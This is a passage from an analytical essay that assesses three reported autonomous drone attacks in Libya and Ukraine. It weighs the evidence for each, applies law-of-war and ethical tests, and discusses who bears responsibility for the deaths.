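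If the expert group fails, supporters could take the treaty to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. They could probably agree on stricter rules there, but those rules would bind only the states that joined. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has the same weakness, since neither the United States nor Russia has joined it.

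## Judging three reported autonomous attacks

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so anyone judging a reported attack has to rely on the general law of war and on the moral tests they accept. In the three best-known cases, from Libya and Ukraine, it is also uncertain how much the drones did by themselves.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed government was fighting to break the siege of Tripoli by the army of Khalifa Haftar, a warlord from the east. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", the latter including the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the key passage.

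The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone, because the "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted aircraft carried out every fatal attack. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but a drone with that ability can also attack while it has a radio link. According to an article in the ICRC's casebook, a person can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. The panel did not explain which mode the drones were in during any attack.

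The panel also reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces from both kinds of weapon, without estimating how many each had caused. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took the experts to imply that autonomous drones had probably killed soldiers. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, noted that the panel had not said so for certain. Both readings are fair, since the panel implied that such deaths were likely but did not establish any. To settle the matter, someone would have to connect a particular death to a particular drone and show how its users had set it.

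The manufacturer's statements do not settle the question either. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the Kargu could strike autonomously. But The Independent reported that, according to STM, the drone uses machine learning to classify objects and so "select and engage targets".

Even if the drones did choose their own targets, the attacks may have been lawful. An army may attack enemy soldiers as they withdraw, because retreating is not surrendering. But a retreating convoy may carry wounded men, who are *hors de combat*, and software that recognises lorries cannot tell whether they are carrying ammunition or casualties.

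### Near Bakhmut, about 2024

The account from Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, describes autonomous killing much more clearly, but it comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist published his account in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026).

He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, they covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, searching a set area and attacking whatever their software recognised. Their operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy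 as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed."

Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says two soldiers died, while Glavcom's article refers to several. Nobody recorded the attack. Bodies and a wrecked truck on an active front are weak evidence of what killed the men, and they cannot show whether one was already wounded or had his hands up.

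Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. The Ukrainian defence ministry forbids the use of AI for the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a drone officer who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop, but his unit's practice neither confirms nor refutes the story.

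Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing what Ukrainian drones can do, and he said that officials were already discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. His part in the test is also unclear, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Aero Center, the company he now runs, was not involved. His claim remains unconfirmed, but it is more credible because he was describing something his government officially forbids, at an event its diplomats had arranged.

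Even if every reported detail is true, the test provides little evidence of how reliable the drones were. The inspection accounted for at most three targets, and nobody has explained publicly what happened to the other drones. If the drones made three correct choices and no mistakes, their true success rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Kokhanovskyy also said that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The law of war forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. His boast at a press event was not itself an order to leave none, and an army may lawfully shell a trench expecting to kill everyone in it. But if the drones' instructions made no exception for men who surrendered, their users would have to explain how anyone in the area could have surrendered.

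### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A Russian drone exploded beside a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The deaths are established, but it is still uncertain how the drone worked.

The main account is a *New York Times* article of 24 August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas, cheap Russian drones that look like model aeroplanes. They concluded that no person had chosen the final target. Their evidence has several parts, which prove different things:

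| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them | They might have been following a programmed route |
| They carried the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars | They could run image-recognition software | They might have used it only to navigate |
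| The unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite signals or a pilot | Whether it chose a target |
| Its code showed which objects it had learned to recognise and attack | It could choose a target by itself | Whether it had done so before it crashed |

The code is the most important evidence, and only the Ukrainian side has described it. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed as its products. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, so there is independent evidence about the equipment in similar drones, but not about the software in this one. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account, reports that Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International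 Studies in Washington, made her comments conditional on the findings being confirmed. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August.

According to the investigators, Russian operators sent the drone to a particular filling station, where it was to pick its own target, probably a propane tank. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the station. It may not have found a tank by then. The three people therefore died because the drone steered badly, not because it misidentified them as soldiers.

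Two Ukrainians who commented on the drone described it very differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said that machines were now making the decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a preprogrammed tool that had learned to track specific objects in virtual reality. They disagree partly about what it means to select a target. If the target was the filling station, people selected it and the drone only had to choose where to hit it, so the drone might not count as autonomous under the draft definition from the UN talks. If the target was a tank, the drone was to select it. Treating a tank as the target would make more sense if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across on the way, but this is unknown.

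Whichever description is right, people apparently chose to attack a filling station in a city. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA capaces de elegir* reports local air-defence officials as saying that Russia has tested these drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, and adds that the reason is unclear. A filling station that serves ordinary drivers is a civilian object. One that supplies an army can be a military objective, but no public evidence suggests that this one did.

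This shows a limit of the argument that some target profiles are safer than others. Propane tanks may be as easy to recognise as hostile radars, but a tank at a barracks looks the same as one at a filling station. A drone could recognise propane tanks perfectly and still attack the wrong ones.

### The same questions for each attack

The answers below are conditional on the reports being accurate, except where they are marked as unknown.

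| Question | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is established? | The UN panel reported attacks by several kinds of drone; whether any killed autonomously is unknown | One drone maker described the test; no official confirmation | Three civilians died; the evidence of autonomous targeting comes mainly from Ukrainian investigators |
| What did people choose? | To pursue retreating forces; the rest is unknown | The search area, the time and the autonomous mode | A filling station and, through the software's training, the kind of object to hit |
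| What was the target profile? | Unknown | Whatever the software recognised; details unknown | Probably propane tanks |
| When could someone last stop the attack? | Unknown | Probably at launch, and no later than the switch to autonomous mode | Probably at launch |
| Could anyone have known of an error by then? | Unknown | Unknown; it would have depended on earlier reconnaissance | Yes, if the error was choosing a civilian object; probably not that the drone would hit this wall |
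| Who is responsible? | Whoever ordered and launched the attacks; names unknown | Whoever planned, approved and launched the test; names unknown | Whoever chose the station and approved the flight; names unknown |
| What might a built-in rule have changed? | Unknown | A ban on targeting people might have saved soldiers on foot | A no-strike list might have prevented the attack, and a safer fuse might have prevented the explosion |

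Most of the answers are unknown for Libya, so nobody can responsibly cite the case as proof that autonomous killing did or did not happen. If operators were in contact with the Kargu-2s, the ordinary ethics of drone warfare apply to the attacks. If not, the attacks resemble the Bakhmut test, with the added danger that civilians may have been using the same roads.

The last chance to abort the Zaporizhzhia attack seems to have passed when the drone took off. The city is between 10 and 20 kilometres from the front. A drone launched 15 kilometres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour would take nine minutes to arrive, long enough for a driver to pull in, fill up and leave, or for people to take shelter beside the wall it was going to hit. The operators could not have known who would be at the filling station, but they could have foreseen that people would be there.

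A fuse that armed only after the drone had recognised its target might have saved the three victims, because a drone that hit a wall first would have been less likely to explode. A no-strike list that included filling stations would have protected more people, but only if the drone's users had wanted one, and they had apparently trained the software to target filling stations.

### Who answers for the deaths

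In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses both Ukrainian cases to argue that current law cannot deal with autonomous weapons. International criminal law requires intent, he writes, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He asks who intended the Zaporizhzhia deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons.

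This argument fits Bakhmut better than Zaporizhzhia. At Bakhmut, nobody knew which people the drones would find. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose a particular filling station. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies, so a prosecutor could bring that charge without proving that anyone meant to kill Bubynets or the two men. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operators knew the station was civilian. That is difficult, but the fact that the drone chose the tank doesn't make it harder. On Miller's account of responsibility, anyone who sent explosives and experimental software into a city should also have known that the drone might crash near people.

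The responsibility gap at Zaporizhzhia therefore looks small in principle but large in practice, because nobody has publicly identified who launched the drone. The same problem would arise if the weapon had been a shell. Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a stronger argument when he warns that it may be impossible to verify what a drone's sensors detected. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about missing operator logs and video. In this case, however, the wreckage reportedly revealed what the drone had been trained to attack, which the remains of a piloted drone would not usually do. Investigators were lucky that the computer was not encrypted, and Russia could easily encrypt the next one.

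Holding companies liable is reasonable when they write and train the targeting software. The case is much weaker for Nvidia, which says it sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and start-ups, does not sell it in Russia and cannot track it after a sale. Making every manufacturer of general-purpose computers liable for their use in war would do little to identify who decided to attack a filling station.

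### What an operator could have changed

An abort button protects civilians only from attacks that the person holding it does not want to make. Suppose the Zaporizhzhia drone had carried an antenna, and a skilled operator had watched its video and been able to take over. The operator might well have steered it around the building and into the propane tanks, where it could have killed more people. Human control would have made the attack more effective but no more acceptable.

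At Bakhmut, an operator could have done more good. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the aim was to kill enemy soldiers, and a person watching the video might have recognised a surrender, a wounded man or a civilian. An army that wants to obey the law can use an operator's power to stop an attack to correct its mistakes. The difference between the two cases does not make one side's drones good and the other's bad. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said his country had spent months testing fully autonomous drones against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said no civilians had been hurt, but that is one government's account of its own weapons. His account is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's ban, unless the ban exempts tests or has changed.

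### Where the tests agree and where they diverge

On the facts alleged, the attack at Zaporizhzhia fails almost every test. It fails those that require someone to be able to intervene, because nobody could. Accounts that accept control through planning do not support it either. Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and understand what their weapons will do, but the attackers here planned to hit an apparently civilian filling station with an experimental drone. The attack also fails Simpson and Müller's standard, because it put civilians in more danger than a law-abiding human army would have. These accounts would agree less strongly if the filling station had been supplying an army, but the attackers would still have had to show that the danger to people nearby was not excessive.

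The tests give different results for a hypothetical, more favourable version of the Bakhmut attack, in which scouts had just confirmed that the area contained enemy soldiers and no civilians, trials had shown the drones to be reliable, and nobody could stop them after launch.

Horowitz and Scharre could accept the attack if the scouts' information stayed accurate throughout the search, and Wood could accept it if the commander understood the drones' limits. Simpson and Müller's standard would permit it too, because no civilian would be in greater danger. The responsibility gap would be narrow, since the commander meant to kill the soldiers in that area. Under the American directive, senior officials could approve the weapon.

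Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject this attack, because they never accept a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid it because the drones target people. Someone who accepts the dignity argument would object even if every soldier was a lawful target, and Leveringhaus would point out that no human operator could choose to show mercy.

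The qualified criterion requires that people have a way to stop such an attack unless they have made sure that the weapon will meet nothing it must not hit. A soldier can surrender or collapse from his wounds while the drone is searching, so clearing the area of civilians is not enough. The commander cannot rule this out in advance, so the favourable version of the Bakhmut attack also fails the criterion.

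A defender of the attack can reply that artillery shells also kill men who are trying to surrender. But a shell lands within about half a minute, whereas the quadcopters searched for an unknown time and could have found a man several minutes after he dropped his rifle. If they searched for only 30 seconds, over a trench that scouts had just watched, this difference would almost disappear, and it would be hard to condemn the drones under the criterion while accepting the shells. The objections from dignity and mercy would remain, because they do not depend on how long the drones searched.

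If the target were an empty military lorry instead, most of those who object to machines killing people would be satisfied, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, because their rule also covers attacks on objects. The attack would meet the qualified criterion only if the commander could be sure that the lorry was empty and that nobody would come near it. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly destroyed a lorry near Bakhmut, but it is not known whether anyone was inside.
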